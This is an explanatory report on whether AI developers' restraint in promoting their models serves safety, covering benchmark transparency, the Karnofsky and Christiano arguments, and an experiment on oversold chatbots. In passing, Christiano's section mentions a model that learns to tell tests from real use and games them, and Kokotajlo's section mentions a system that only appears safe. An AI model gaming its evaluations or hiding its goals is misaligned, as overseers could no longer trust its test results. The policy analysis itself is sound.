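# AI developers' public claims: whether restraint in promotion serves safety, and how hype affects trust and scrutiny

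## What AI developers tell the public, and what restraint means

AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train advanced artificial intelligence models. Well-known examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each decides how much to tell the public about what its models can do, and how heavily to promote those abilities. People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI, disagree about how developers should make these decisions.

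Some people want AI developers to make fewer impressive announcements because they think a striking result attracts money and spurs rivals on, and a faster race leaves less time to prepare for the dangers. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, has urged AI companies to avoid hype for roughly this reason. Others want developers to tell the public more, because governments, voters and independent researchers cannot prepare for abilities they have never heard of. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that sharing what models can and cannot do reduces risk even if it attracts investment.

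An announcement can be anything from a short advertisement to a test report hundreds of pages long. Whether a developer should say less depends on what it would say, to whom, and whether anyone could detect a false claim.

### Where developers speak, and who can check

Most people learn about a new model from a launch post, the article a developer publishes on its website on release day, or from a filmed demonstration. Developers also publish benchmark results, which are scores on a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a system card, which reports the model's test results, limits and risks. Executives give interviews, and staff publish essays. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must also file a prospectus, a legal document that describes its business and the risks it faces.

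| Channel | Main readers | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Customers, reporters | Anyone with access to the model |
| Demonstration | General public, investors | Users who can repeat the task; nobody outside sees the failed attempts |
| Benchmark result | Researchers, business buyers, rival labs | Testers who have the same questions and settings |
| System card | Researchers, regulators, specialist reporters | Outside testers for some results, only staff for the rest |
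| Executive interview | General public, investors, politicians | Nobody, if the claim is a forecast, until its date arrives |
| Essay | Policymakers, researchers, possible recruits | Readers can test the argument, but not the inside knowledge behind it |
| Share prospectus | Investors and their lawyers | Securities regulators, auditors and, after a lawsuit, courts |

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmark scores as an important marketing tool. Few people check these scores, although they look easy to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party (not always the developer) had reported a score. At least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length, was missing for 96.5% of the scores. On the 180 pairs that both a developer and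 an outsider had reported, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings and developers gave none.

Developers can document their benchmark tests poorly without cheating. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which outside evaluators often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported, and in which developers frequently prompted their models in nonstandard ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of models' ability based on benchmarks that leading labs publicize with estimates based on other benchmarks. If labs were training models specifically for the publicized benchmarks or picking flattering results, their models should look better on that set, but the paper found no statistically significant evidence that they did. Both findings can be true, because a developer may choose a prompt that suits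 its model without having designed the model to do well on the benchmark.

System cards contain more, but their coverage is uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, the shorter ancestors of system cards, and found that over 90% included technical categories, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. Readers must also take much of even a full card on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely lets a reader tell whether a company softened or withheld its bad results.

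Developers also say different things to different audiences. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) compared 424 OpenAI web articles with 180 of the company's research publications. Law and policy, governance, and engineering reliability formed fairly separate topics in the research publications, but the web articles grouped governance, security, reliability and transparency together as safety. A member of the public and an academic could both follow OpenAI closely and form different ideas of what the company means by "safety".

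Anthropic's prospectus, public since October 26, 2026, both promotes the company and discloses the dangers of its technology. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the filing of its rival SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In them, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the company also conceded there that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long said similar things in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%, an estimate outsiders cannot verify.

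A commentary in The State of AI argues that such talk had carried little risk for Anthropic and had even been commercially useful, whereas a company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. Liability does encourage candor, but it also encourages companies to list more risks, because they have more to fear from omitting a risk than from including one. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, observed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The inclusion of a risk in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that management expects it to happen.

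### Why developers promote

The obvious reason AI developers promote their systems is to attract customers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US congressional hearings, notes that OpenAI has likened using its model to chatting with a friend who has "PhD-level intelligence", and that Google and IBM have advertised AI agents as able to act for users with little or no oversight.

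Investors matter at least as much, because training advanced models costs more than most developers earn. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) describes a "novelty trap", in which funders with plenty of money and short deadlines reward researchers who exaggerate the speed and inventiveness of their work and play down doubts about its reliability. The paper also describes a loop in which developers' claims shape news coverage, coverage shapes funding and regulation, and these shape what developers build and say next.

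A good reputation also attracts staff. The State of AI reports that Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. A lab competing for a small pool of specialists can recruit by warning about AI as effectively as by boasting about it.

Governments are a harder audience, because a claim that pleases investors may alarm regulators. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic facing this problem in September 2026. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its new Astra model might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic, after customer complaints, advertised 85% fewer interventions by its safeguards on medical and biological questions. Both companies were trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses would grow fast and officials that their models were under control.

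Some incentives also lead companies to say less. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced in a few dry sentences that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. It did so under a US securities rule that restricts what a company may say about a planned share sale. This kind of restraint is a legal precaution, unrelated to slowing an AI race.

### Hype, and one model described four ways

Thais defines AI hype as any claim about performance, story about capability or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. The evidence must come from well-designed, reproducible research, the result must hold outside the original experiment, and the wording must be exact. By this standard, a developer whose model scores well on a multiple-choice test may report the score but not claim that the model understands language.

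*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) follows the philosopher Adriana Placani, who instead defines hype as the misrepresentation and overinflation of what AI can do. Suppose a developer boasts of an ability that it has not tested, and tests later confirm the boast. Under Thais's definition this was still hype, because the developer had no evidence when it spoke, but under Placani's it is hard to say what the developer misrepresented. Thais's definition is more useful for judging a company's conduct because outsiders can apply it on the day of the launch.

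A hypothetical example shows how hype differs from similar kinds of claims. A developer tests its new model, Heron, on 200 software bugs. Heron fixes 105 of the 120 bugs in small programs and 15 of the 80 in large ones.

- **Overclaiming:** "Heron does the work of a senior engineer." The test gives no support for this.
- **Accurate reporting:** "Heron repaired 120 of 200 bugs, but fewer than one in five in large programs." The developer adds the settings, so that others can repeat the test.
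- **Understatement:** "Heron is an experimental tool that sometimes catches typing errors."
- **Silence:** The developer publishes nothing about Heron's abilities, and either sells it without comment or keeps it for its own programmers.

A developer can also overclaim with accurate numbers. "Heron repairs seven bugs in eight" is correct for small programs but would badly mislead a bank with a large one. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, treat this as a distinct kind of failure, in which a company sells a system for a purpose it cannot reliably serve. They also borrow the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, for criticism that exaggerates the powers of the technology it attacks. A developer's warnings about its own product can also exaggerate its powers, and some critics said Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview did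 this.

A developer can promote a claim widely or quietly, whether or not the claim is accurate. It could put the accurate sentence about Heron on billboards, or the exaggerated one in a footnote. This distinction separates the two sides of the opening dispute. Accurate reporting resolves the complaint that users are misled, since that complaint applies only to claims that go beyond the evidence. It doesn't resolve the complaint about racing, because a rival who reads that Heron repairs most bugs in small programs has a reason to hurry even if the claim is true.

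### Saying less, releasing less, building more slowly

Restraint in promotion means making fewer, later or more modest public statements about capabilities than the developer could. People often confuse it with restraint in release, which means delaying or limiting access to a finished model. OpenAI limited access to Astra while drawing attention to it. The company announced that the model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that its strongest capabilities in that area would at first be reserved for trusted testers. A developer could also do the reverse and offer a powerful model to everyone with a two-line notice.

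Keeping quiet about a model or locking it away doesn't slow development, because the company can still train the next one at full speed. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a way to slow the work itself. All leading developers would stop certain research whenever one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model, and would resume only after analyzing the danger and putting precautions in place. This requires developers to tell each other about dangerous capabilities, so the scheme would fail if they kept those findings to themselves.

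Keeping a model in-house can also shield it from outside scrutiny. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note that developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, in which case outsiders who test the public products will learn little about those systems.

### Trust, scrutiny and three questions

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, following earlier research, defines trust in an automated system as the attitude that the system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the act of using what the system produces. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) takes this term from the researchers Lee and See, and calls too much trust overtrust and too little undertrust. A programmer who accepts Heron's repairs to a large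 program without reading them shows overtrust, and one who refuses its help with small programs shows undertrust.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter test, under which trust is appropriate only if the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. Someone who trusts Heron with small programs because of a charming advertisement has the right amount of trust by luck, and would trust a worse model just as much if its advertisement were equally charming.

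People also trust or distrust AI developers themselves. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observe in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that passengers trust the laws, norms and institutions around an aircraft maker, rather than its publicity about safety. AI developers could similarly earn trust by making verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. "Heron repaired 120 of 200 bugs" is such a claim, while calling Heron "a senior engineer" barely counts as one. Rival developers need verifiable claims as much as customers do, because a lab that can confirm that its competitors are not skimping on safety has less reason to do so itself.

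Scrutiny is checking by people outside the company, including reporters, researchers, testers, investors, regulators and courts. It ranges from a user trying a demonstration at home to an audit with access to confidential records.

The dispute over promotion involves three questions about evidence: whether promotion brings more capable AI sooner, whether it leads people to rely on AI where they should not or avoid it where it would help, and whether it brings developers more or less scrutiny. Promotion may help safety in one of these ways and harm it in another. A heavily promoted but accurate launch of Heron might spur rivals to move faster, inform its users well and attract many testers. Judging the launch overall means weighing those effects against each other.

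No single kind of evidence can settle all three questions. Theoretical work, mostly mathematical models of races, can identify the conditions under which publicity raises risk, but not whether real companies meet them. Experiments are strongest on reliance, because a researcher can keep the AI system the same, change what people hear about it and watch what they do. But nobody can rerun the whole industry with quieter companies. Case histories do cover the industry, and they can establish that money or a rival's product followed an announcement, but not how much would have come anyway. Surveys record attitudes, but they can't show whether people's trust is well placed without a separate measure of how the system performs. Legal records are especially strong evidence of whether a claim was misleading. They are weaker evidence of its effects because, as Raji and colleagues explain, the US Federal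 Trade Commission can act against a deceptive claim without showing that the company meant to deceive or that anyone believed it.

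## Arguments over whether less promotion would reduce risk

### Karnofsky's case against hype

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *What AI companies can do today to help* that "the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better." Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research.

Karnofsky argued that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), safety standards and protection against the theft of models were all at an early stage. He hoped that they would improve with time, along with general understanding of the dangers. In his view, a striking demonstration shortens that time by attracting money. If a lot of money arrives quickly, some of it will fund companies that race to build the most powerful AI with little regard for the risks.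 A careful developer that gives such a demonstration may therefore end up with less time to prepare and more competitors who are reckless.

People may also draw the wrong lesson from a demonstration. Karnofsky argued that some of the main dangers are hard to understand, whereas anyone can grasp that AI is powerful and frightening, and conclude that people like themselves should be the ones to build it. A minister who thinks this way would rather fund a national AI project than a safety institute.

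Some people thought this advice came too late, since AI was already getting enormous attention. Karnofsky replied that the public moves on quickly from any story, that AI could still astonish people many times because there was much it couldn't yet do, and that investment had plenty of room to grow. Investment has since grown many times over, as he said it could, but it's unclear how much hype contributed, because AI products also began to earn large revenues.

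Others thought hype was useful because it shows society what is coming. Karnofsky worried that hype gives people a skewed picture. He expected companies to patch visible misbehavior in ways that only looked like solutions. He also thought that once AI became very powerful, change would come too fast for society to adapt to each harm as it appeared.

This answer is less convincing because a developer can explain the risks to people who misread a demonstration, whereas people who are told nothing keep whatever beliefs they already had. Karnofsky went further and wrote that AI companies generally shouldn't try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. Sam Ward, a reader who agreed with almost everything else, told Karnofsky that the technology industry's habit of playing down government involvement seems harmful when the technology is this powerful.

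Karnofsky opposed speeding up AI progress because he put the chance of AI transforming the world within ten years at 10% or more. But he called his view a best guess and listed reasons why faster progress might be better. If progress were slower, the balance of power between countries might get worse, so that the wrong government would lead when the most powerful AI arrived. There would also be more computers to run copies of it by then, and events might move more abruptly. He accepted that a careful company has to recruit staff and raise money, which is hard without showing what it has built.

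He disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI and held equity in both companies. His advice matched what Anthropic had done in 2022, when it held back its first Claude model.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. That July, he recorded an interview for 80,000 Hours, published as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His wife was then Anthropic's president, and he said he was "not exactly a neutral party". He said that most AI companies don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He predicted that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would celebrate and hire more easily, and that if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, progress would slow only slightly.

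He would still like AI to slow down, and he thinks a slowdown is worth more now than it was ten years ago, when people would have done little with the extra time. He also named informing the world as one of the main ways a leading developer can reduce risk. A developer can study how its own models behave, in tests and in use, and publish what it learns.

These views weaken one part of his 2023 case. If rivals are already moving as fast as they can, a quiet launch won't slow them down. His argument about money still holds, because promotion may still attract new investors or governments. Karnofsky was also discussing whether a company should leave the race, and a company can promote its work less without leaving.

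Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that restraint might have worked better around 2019 to 2021, when only two or three labs led the field and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky agreed the effect would have been larger then but doubted it would have been huge.

### Christiano's case for sharing what models can do

Paul Christiano argued for openness in the summer of 2023, when he ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team (now METR) tested models for dangerous abilities. The team was deciding how much of its work to publish. Christiano wanted it to share its test tasks, its results and frank descriptions of the models' strengths and weaknesses. He also wanted it to share some details of how the systems worked when it couldn't separate those details from the results.

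He worried most about underestimating what AI models can do. A lab decides how much to spend on security by estimating what a thief could do with its model, so a low estimate leads to weak security. Even a lab that wants to be careful can make this mistake. For example, it may believe that its model can't distinguish a test from real use, and so trust the results of tests that the model has learned to game.

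He thought governments respond mostly to abilities they know about. He expected evidence of dangerous abilities to do more than anything else to produce new policy, unless an AI system caused a frightening accident first. He also expected such evidence to matter more for policy than for investment or researchers' interest.

Christiano also argued that officials, academics and the public learn the most from published tests, because people who build language models already have a good feel for what the models can do. The people pushing hardest for progress learn the least, and they are already running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so extra enthusiasm adds less than it would in a neglected field.

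He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. If sharing cut the risk by 20%, for example, the acceleration it caused would add back 2% to 4%. He called the ratio a wild guess, and nobody has measured either the benefits or the harm.

The claim that insiders already know is plausible for engineers at rival labs, but Karnofsky worried largely about newcomers with money. Investors and heads of government are outsiders too. The same published result may lead one official to write safety rules and another to fund a national AI program.

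### What a day of delay is worth

Christiano also argued that some acceleration does little harm. His argument depends on an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that nobody has yet made. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models and far less on agents, systems in which a language model works through a task step by step and uses tools. If companies neglected agents for years and then invested heavily in them, AI would improve suddenly, whereas making the easy improvements early would leave fewer for later and slow progress then.

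Suppose that speeding AI up by one day now returns *c* days later on, and that a later day is worth *w* present days. The speed-up costs one present day and gives back *c* days worth *w* each:

net gain = *c* × *w* − 1

Christiano guessed that *c* was 0.5 for work on agents. He put *w* at about 2, because researchers will be able to study dangerous systems directly once they exist, and many more people will be working on the problem. With these numbers the net gain is zero. He was sympathetic to values of *c* from 0 to 0.9, which give results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. The table also shows the net gain if a later day is worth more or less than he guessed.

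| Net gain, in present days | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| *c* = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| *c* = 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

He thought *w* might double several times over for government policy, which would move the answer toward the right-hand column. But his estimate of *c* applied only to agents. He noted that *c* must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings powerful AI a day sooner. He put *c* above zero for neglected kinds of software work and well below zero for improvements in the quality and supply of chips. If *c* were −0.2 and *w* were 2, each day of acceleration would be equivalent to losing 1.4 days.

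Christiano's formula therefore gives little reason to think that hype in general is harmless. A published test that helps people build better agents might do no net harm, but by his reasoning a spectacular launch that raises money for chip factories probably would. Money that only buys existing chips falls somewhere in between, because it gives labs one quick boost and then they have to wait for manufacturers to make more.

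The formula also assumes there will be a later period in which to regain the lost time. One reader pointed out that this fails if the next big jump in ability is the disaster. If the chance of that is one in ten, Christiano's guesses give 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 − 1 = −0.1, a loss of a tenth of a day.

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had already criticized the overhang argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), objecting that using up an overhang is the same as finding new abilities sooner. Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and labs then began training models to use it. Conjecture believed the public's ignorance had drastically slowed progress. Christiano disagreed,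 writing that several people had found the trick independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it spread slowly because few people had access to the model and the trick didn't yet work very well.

The Conjecture researchers also argued that compounding turns a small advance today into a large one later. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind showed that this is wrong for ordinary exponential growth. If ability doubles every year, a one-off improvement of 6% makes every later level arrive about one month early, and that gap never widens. This objection holds only while the growth rate stays the same. If hype attracts funding, and the funding pays for results that attract more hype, ability could come to double every 11 months instead of every 12. A level eight doublings away would then arrive eight months early, and more distant levels would arrive earlier still.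 The size of the effect therefore depends on whether promotion gives AI a one-off boost or raises its growth rate, and neither side had evidence on this.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed a different part of Christiano's argument. Christiano thought agents were an unusually safe form of AI because they work in steps that people can read and check. Habryka replied that elaborate agents barely worked in 2023 and seldom beat a well-written prompt. He expected labs to train agents end to end, rewarding them for completing complicated tasks, and thought the results would be very hard to audit. Labs have since relied heavily on this kind of training, as Habryka expected, though their models still write out much of their reasoning in ordinary words, as Christiano expected. Habryka rejected the claim that better agents are good for safety, but he still guessed that sharing information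 about what models can do was good overall, since the case for sharing doesn't depend on that claim.

### A survey of safety researchers

Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, faced the same choice in September 2023. She wanted to fund better measurements of what language models could do in the real world, but she expected this work to bring superhuman AI somewhat sooner. She was wary of the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when any one of many people can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic will take it, even if most others think it harmful.

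Cotra sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing extreme risks from AI. Thirty replied. Of these, 25 were positive or leaned positive about the funding, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Their first instincts had been more mixed, with 16 liking the plan and 11 feeling torn. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply were opposed, supporters would still make up 25 of the 47, or 53%.

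One critic said that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had considerable influence over funding in the field, chose whom to survey, and opened her message by saying that she wanted to launch the program. She could also see who wrote each reply, so anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to be agreeable. Cotra disclosed that she was married to Christiano, and she barred his evaluations team from applying. The criticism is fair, and it makes the size of the majority hard to trust. It casts less doubt on the finding that outright opposition was rare, since several respondents criticized the plan under their own names.

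Habryka leaned positive about the plan, but his view depended on the cost. He thought funding a $5 million training run to teach models to play many games would be bad, while funding small experiments under $1 million would probably be good. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI, had no idea whether the plan would help. He feared that tests would give people false confidence, and that nobody had a workable plan for responding when a test found something dangerous.

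In its call for benchmarks, Open Philanthropy observed that almost no existing tests measured progress toward the extreme abilities that many experts thought possible within years. A companion call, *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants. In a later, gloomier call, Open Philanthropy wrote that capability tests were not on track for the role people expected them to play, and that outside testers already struggled to get access to models. This partly supports Soares, because governments can't plan around tests that outsiders can't run.

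The respondents judged a grant program for measurement and were not asked about launch events, advertisements or interviews, so the survey can't settle whether developers should promote their models less.

### The case against building advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was among those who gave Cotra an unqualified "positive". He once thought that openness about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least as good as the best human at every mental task, would set off a race that the least careful developer would win. He explained why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he leads.

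Kokotajlo guessed that labs already announced new abilities three to nine months after achieving them. He expected the gap to widen as AI approached human level, because a lab's leaders would fear that an announcement would anger the public, spur rivals to move faster or lead the government to shut them down. The lab could use the system to build stronger ones while it was still secret. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

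Kokotajlo compared a small group judging whether an AI system is safe to the handful of Manhattan Project physicists who had to work out whether the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists could calculate the answer from known physical laws, but nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a trained AI will have. He therefore thought that such a group, under pressure and with a stake in the outcome, would probably approve a system that only appeared safe. If the system did obey them, he thought, they would hold more power than any group in history.

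He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of what a lab announces. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and he expects the Chinese government to learn of American progress in the same way. If so, secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed.

Kokotajlo proposed that once a lab's systems passed an agreed level, the lab would publish its best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it used internally. It would also publish its reasons for thinking the systems safe, and let employees criticize those reasons in public without asking permission. It would still keep its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from terrorists. He estimated that this openness would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to work on checking safety, but admitted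 that some bad actors would also learn about new abilities sooner.

One reader objected that these measures would leak a great deal to competitors, who would learn which lines of research worked, could use the published scores to raise very large investments, and might train their own models on the outputs. Another replied that people in the industry and investors already know roughly what is going on, while the wider public has no credible source and can dismiss the reports as hype. Christiano's argument for openness makes the same assumption about who already knows, so both arguments depend on it.

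Kokotajlo's argument is strongest against hiding a system altogether. It is much weaker against a lab that publishes its test scores in a plain document without a launch event, because that lab would limit its promotion while still giving outsiders most of what he asks for.

### What people infer from silence

People draw conclusions from silence, which gives economists another reason to doubt that a developer can simply keep quiet. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a seller who knows its product's quality will reveal it, because buyers assume the worst about any seller who doesn't.

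Suppose every developer has tested how well its model resists misuse. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and anyone can verify a published score. If all developers stay silent, customers assume each one scored 50, the average, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Once they do, customers infer that the rest average 25, so developers above 25 publish too. This continues until only a developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

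The result changes if publishing harms a developer, for example by revealing secrets or attracting critics. If that harm is equivalent to losing 10 points, a developer with a score of *t* is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when *t* − 10 equals *t*/2, the average score of developers at or below *t*. That happens at 20, so developers with scores under 20 stay silent.

A developer's silence is also harder to interpret if some developers never ran the test. If a quarter of them didn't, and customers can't tell which, developers scoring below about 33 can withhold their results and pass as untested. This is close to the real situation, since model cards often leave out safety categories without explanation.

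People are also more trusting than the theory assumes. In laboratory games run by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, when one player withheld a score, the other overestimated it. A developer with bad safety results may therefore benefit from withholding them, even when a fully suspicious public would punish it for doing so.

Under the theory, a lab that stays quiet about a model's abilities to avoid a race will calm rivals only if they conclude that it has nothing impressive. Investors and recruits who draw the same conclusion will go elsewhere. The lab can brief investors in private, but each additional person it briefs makes it more likely that rivals will hear. If rivals suspect that the lab is hiding something, its silence may even frighten them into moving faster.

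If all labs agreed to announce results only in a standard report, nobody could take one lab's lack of a launch event as a sign of weakness. Restraint by a single company puts that company at a greater disadvantage and is less effective, which helps explain why Karnofsky expected tricky trade-offs with recruiting and fundraising.

### Amodei's different reasons for saying little

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also defended a kind of reticence, though he hardly mentioned racing. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he explained why he and his company had said little about the benefits of powerful AI. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks, so talking about risks did more good. He added that an AI company that dwells on the benefits can look like a propagandist, or as if it wants to distract people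 from the dangers. He also disliked executives who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and thought a science-fiction tone made people take the subject less seriously.

These reasons for avoiding a certain way of talking would apply even if no rival were listening, and they concern only talk about benefits. Amodei said that he would probably keep talking a lot about risks, and describing a risk vividly usually requires describing what the AI can do.

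Dario Amodei then set aside his reasons for saying little about AI's benefits and wrote a long essay about them, because he thought people need hope as well as fear. He imagined AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, and wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026. He stated his predictions earnestly but called them guesses. That may be modest enough for readers who worry about propaganda, but readers who share Karnofsky's worry about money and rivals have more to object to, because the chief executive of a leading lab was publicly saying that such valuable technology might be two years away.

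In January 2026, Amodei warned of AI's dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Anthropic did not extend its restraint in promotion to the essay's launch. Axios received the 38-page essay before publication, and its article *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported both the warning and that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Readers of the warning therefore also learned how capable the company's systems were. Later that year, Amodei and other lab leaders publicly supported slower development.

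### Where the two sides conflict

Karnofsky and Christiano disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Karnofsky criticized flashy demonstrations, while Christiano defended measuring what models can do. In the same essay, Karnofsky urged companies to develop safety standards of the form "an AI system is dangerous if it can do this", which can't be applied without such measurement. Christiano would have hesitated to speed up work on agents deliberately, even though he thought it might be harmless. Neither argument gives a developer a reason to release a demonstration that hides the model's failures, because it attracts money and attention without showing governments what the model can reliably do.

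Demonstrations don't always speed up AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists ways to slow the technology down, including publishing less research that helps other labs and producing compelling demonstrations of risk. Grace also points out that restraint in technology is common. Safety or ethical concerns have held back nuclear energy, human cloning and vaccine trials, all of which could have been valuable. These examples make slowing AI seem less far-fetched, but in most of them the restraint came from laws, regulators or strong social disapproval, and few involved companies merely promoting their technology less.

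Measuring AI models' abilities can also promote the models, so testing can conflict with restraint in promotion. *Against credulous AI hype* criticizes commentators for accepting rising benchmark scores uncritically and repeating the advertising of billion-dollar companies. A reader of Christiano's argument worried that labs would compete for the highest score on tests of dangerous abilities to show that their model was the most capable. The reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models, without naming the model that achieved it. The evaluations team replied that it had done something similar by reporting how many of the tested agents completed each task.

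This format gives labs less to boast about, but everyone still learns that some model can now do the task. Another commenter thought this knowledge was the main cause of acceleration. The commenter argued that when the Japanese company Sakana AI built a system that could carry out some scientific research from start to finish, the details of the system mattered less to other labs than learning that it was possible. But the fact that a model has a new capability is also what Christiano most wanted governments to know.

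A developer could report a dangerous ability privately to governments and selected testers. Rivals and investors would then learn less, at least until someone leaked the report. But the testers would be few, the officials might lack the expertise to question what they heard, and the public could not object to a decision it knew nothing about. Kokotajlo's warning about secrecy applies here too.

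## Experiments on what people are told about an AI before they use it

A modest launch changes what customers expect of an AI, and researchers can test this effect directly. It may or may not also slow the race between AI developers.

### One model, three descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a launch post in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person worked with one of six language models: a weak, a middling and a strong model from each of two families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

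Before starting, every participant saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For 54 people, the page described the model they were about to use. Another 54, the "oversold" group, read about a stronger model than the one they used, such as GPT-5 when they were using GPT-3.5. The remaining 54, the "undersold" group, read about a weaker one.

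| What the page described | Perceived intelligence before use (1–7) | Expected usefulness and ease of use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model (oversold) | 5.46 | 4.21 |
| The model in use | 5.33 | 4.05 |
| A weaker model (undersold) | 4.79 | 3.96 |

Underselling the chatbot lowered its perceived intelligence by 0.54 points compared with an accurate page, while overselling raised it by 0.13, a difference that could be due to chance. Overselling may have had little effect because people already expect any chatbot to be clever.

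Participants then used their model for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to an employer about a job, and inventing funny phrases from initials such as YOLD. Afterwards the oversold group rated their model lower than before, and the undersold group rated theirs higher. The gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. Morabito and colleagues report only how much the ratings changed, not the final ratings, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear.

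It is surprising that any gap remained. Nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest, so 36 of the 54 people in the oversold group had the weakest model, and 36 of the 54 in the undersold group had the strongest. If people had judged only by experience, the undersold group should have ended up giving higher ratings.

The researchers describe giving participants the first questionnaire before the landing page. If that was the real order, the page can't have caused the initial gap, and the later narrowing may be two unusual groups moving back toward the average. But chance would produce a gap in perceived intelligence this large less than once in a thousand tries, so the researchers more likely misdescribed the order.

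People also prompted differently, mainly when inventing phrases. The oversold group sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together. The undersold group wrote fewer and longer messages and more often built on the model's suggestions. The phrases the oversold group submitted were also closer to the model's wording, scoring 0.32 against 0.17 for similarity. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the landing page. But the oversold group mostly had weak models, and people tend to send more messages when a chatbot keeps producing bad jokes, whatever the landing page said.

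The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work once the researchers accounted for stronger models leading to better work. However, the measure of quality was rough, so the study could have missed a small effect. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades agreed only weakly with those of human raters. The human raters agreed just as weakly with each other, which is unsurprising when they are judging how funny a phrase is.

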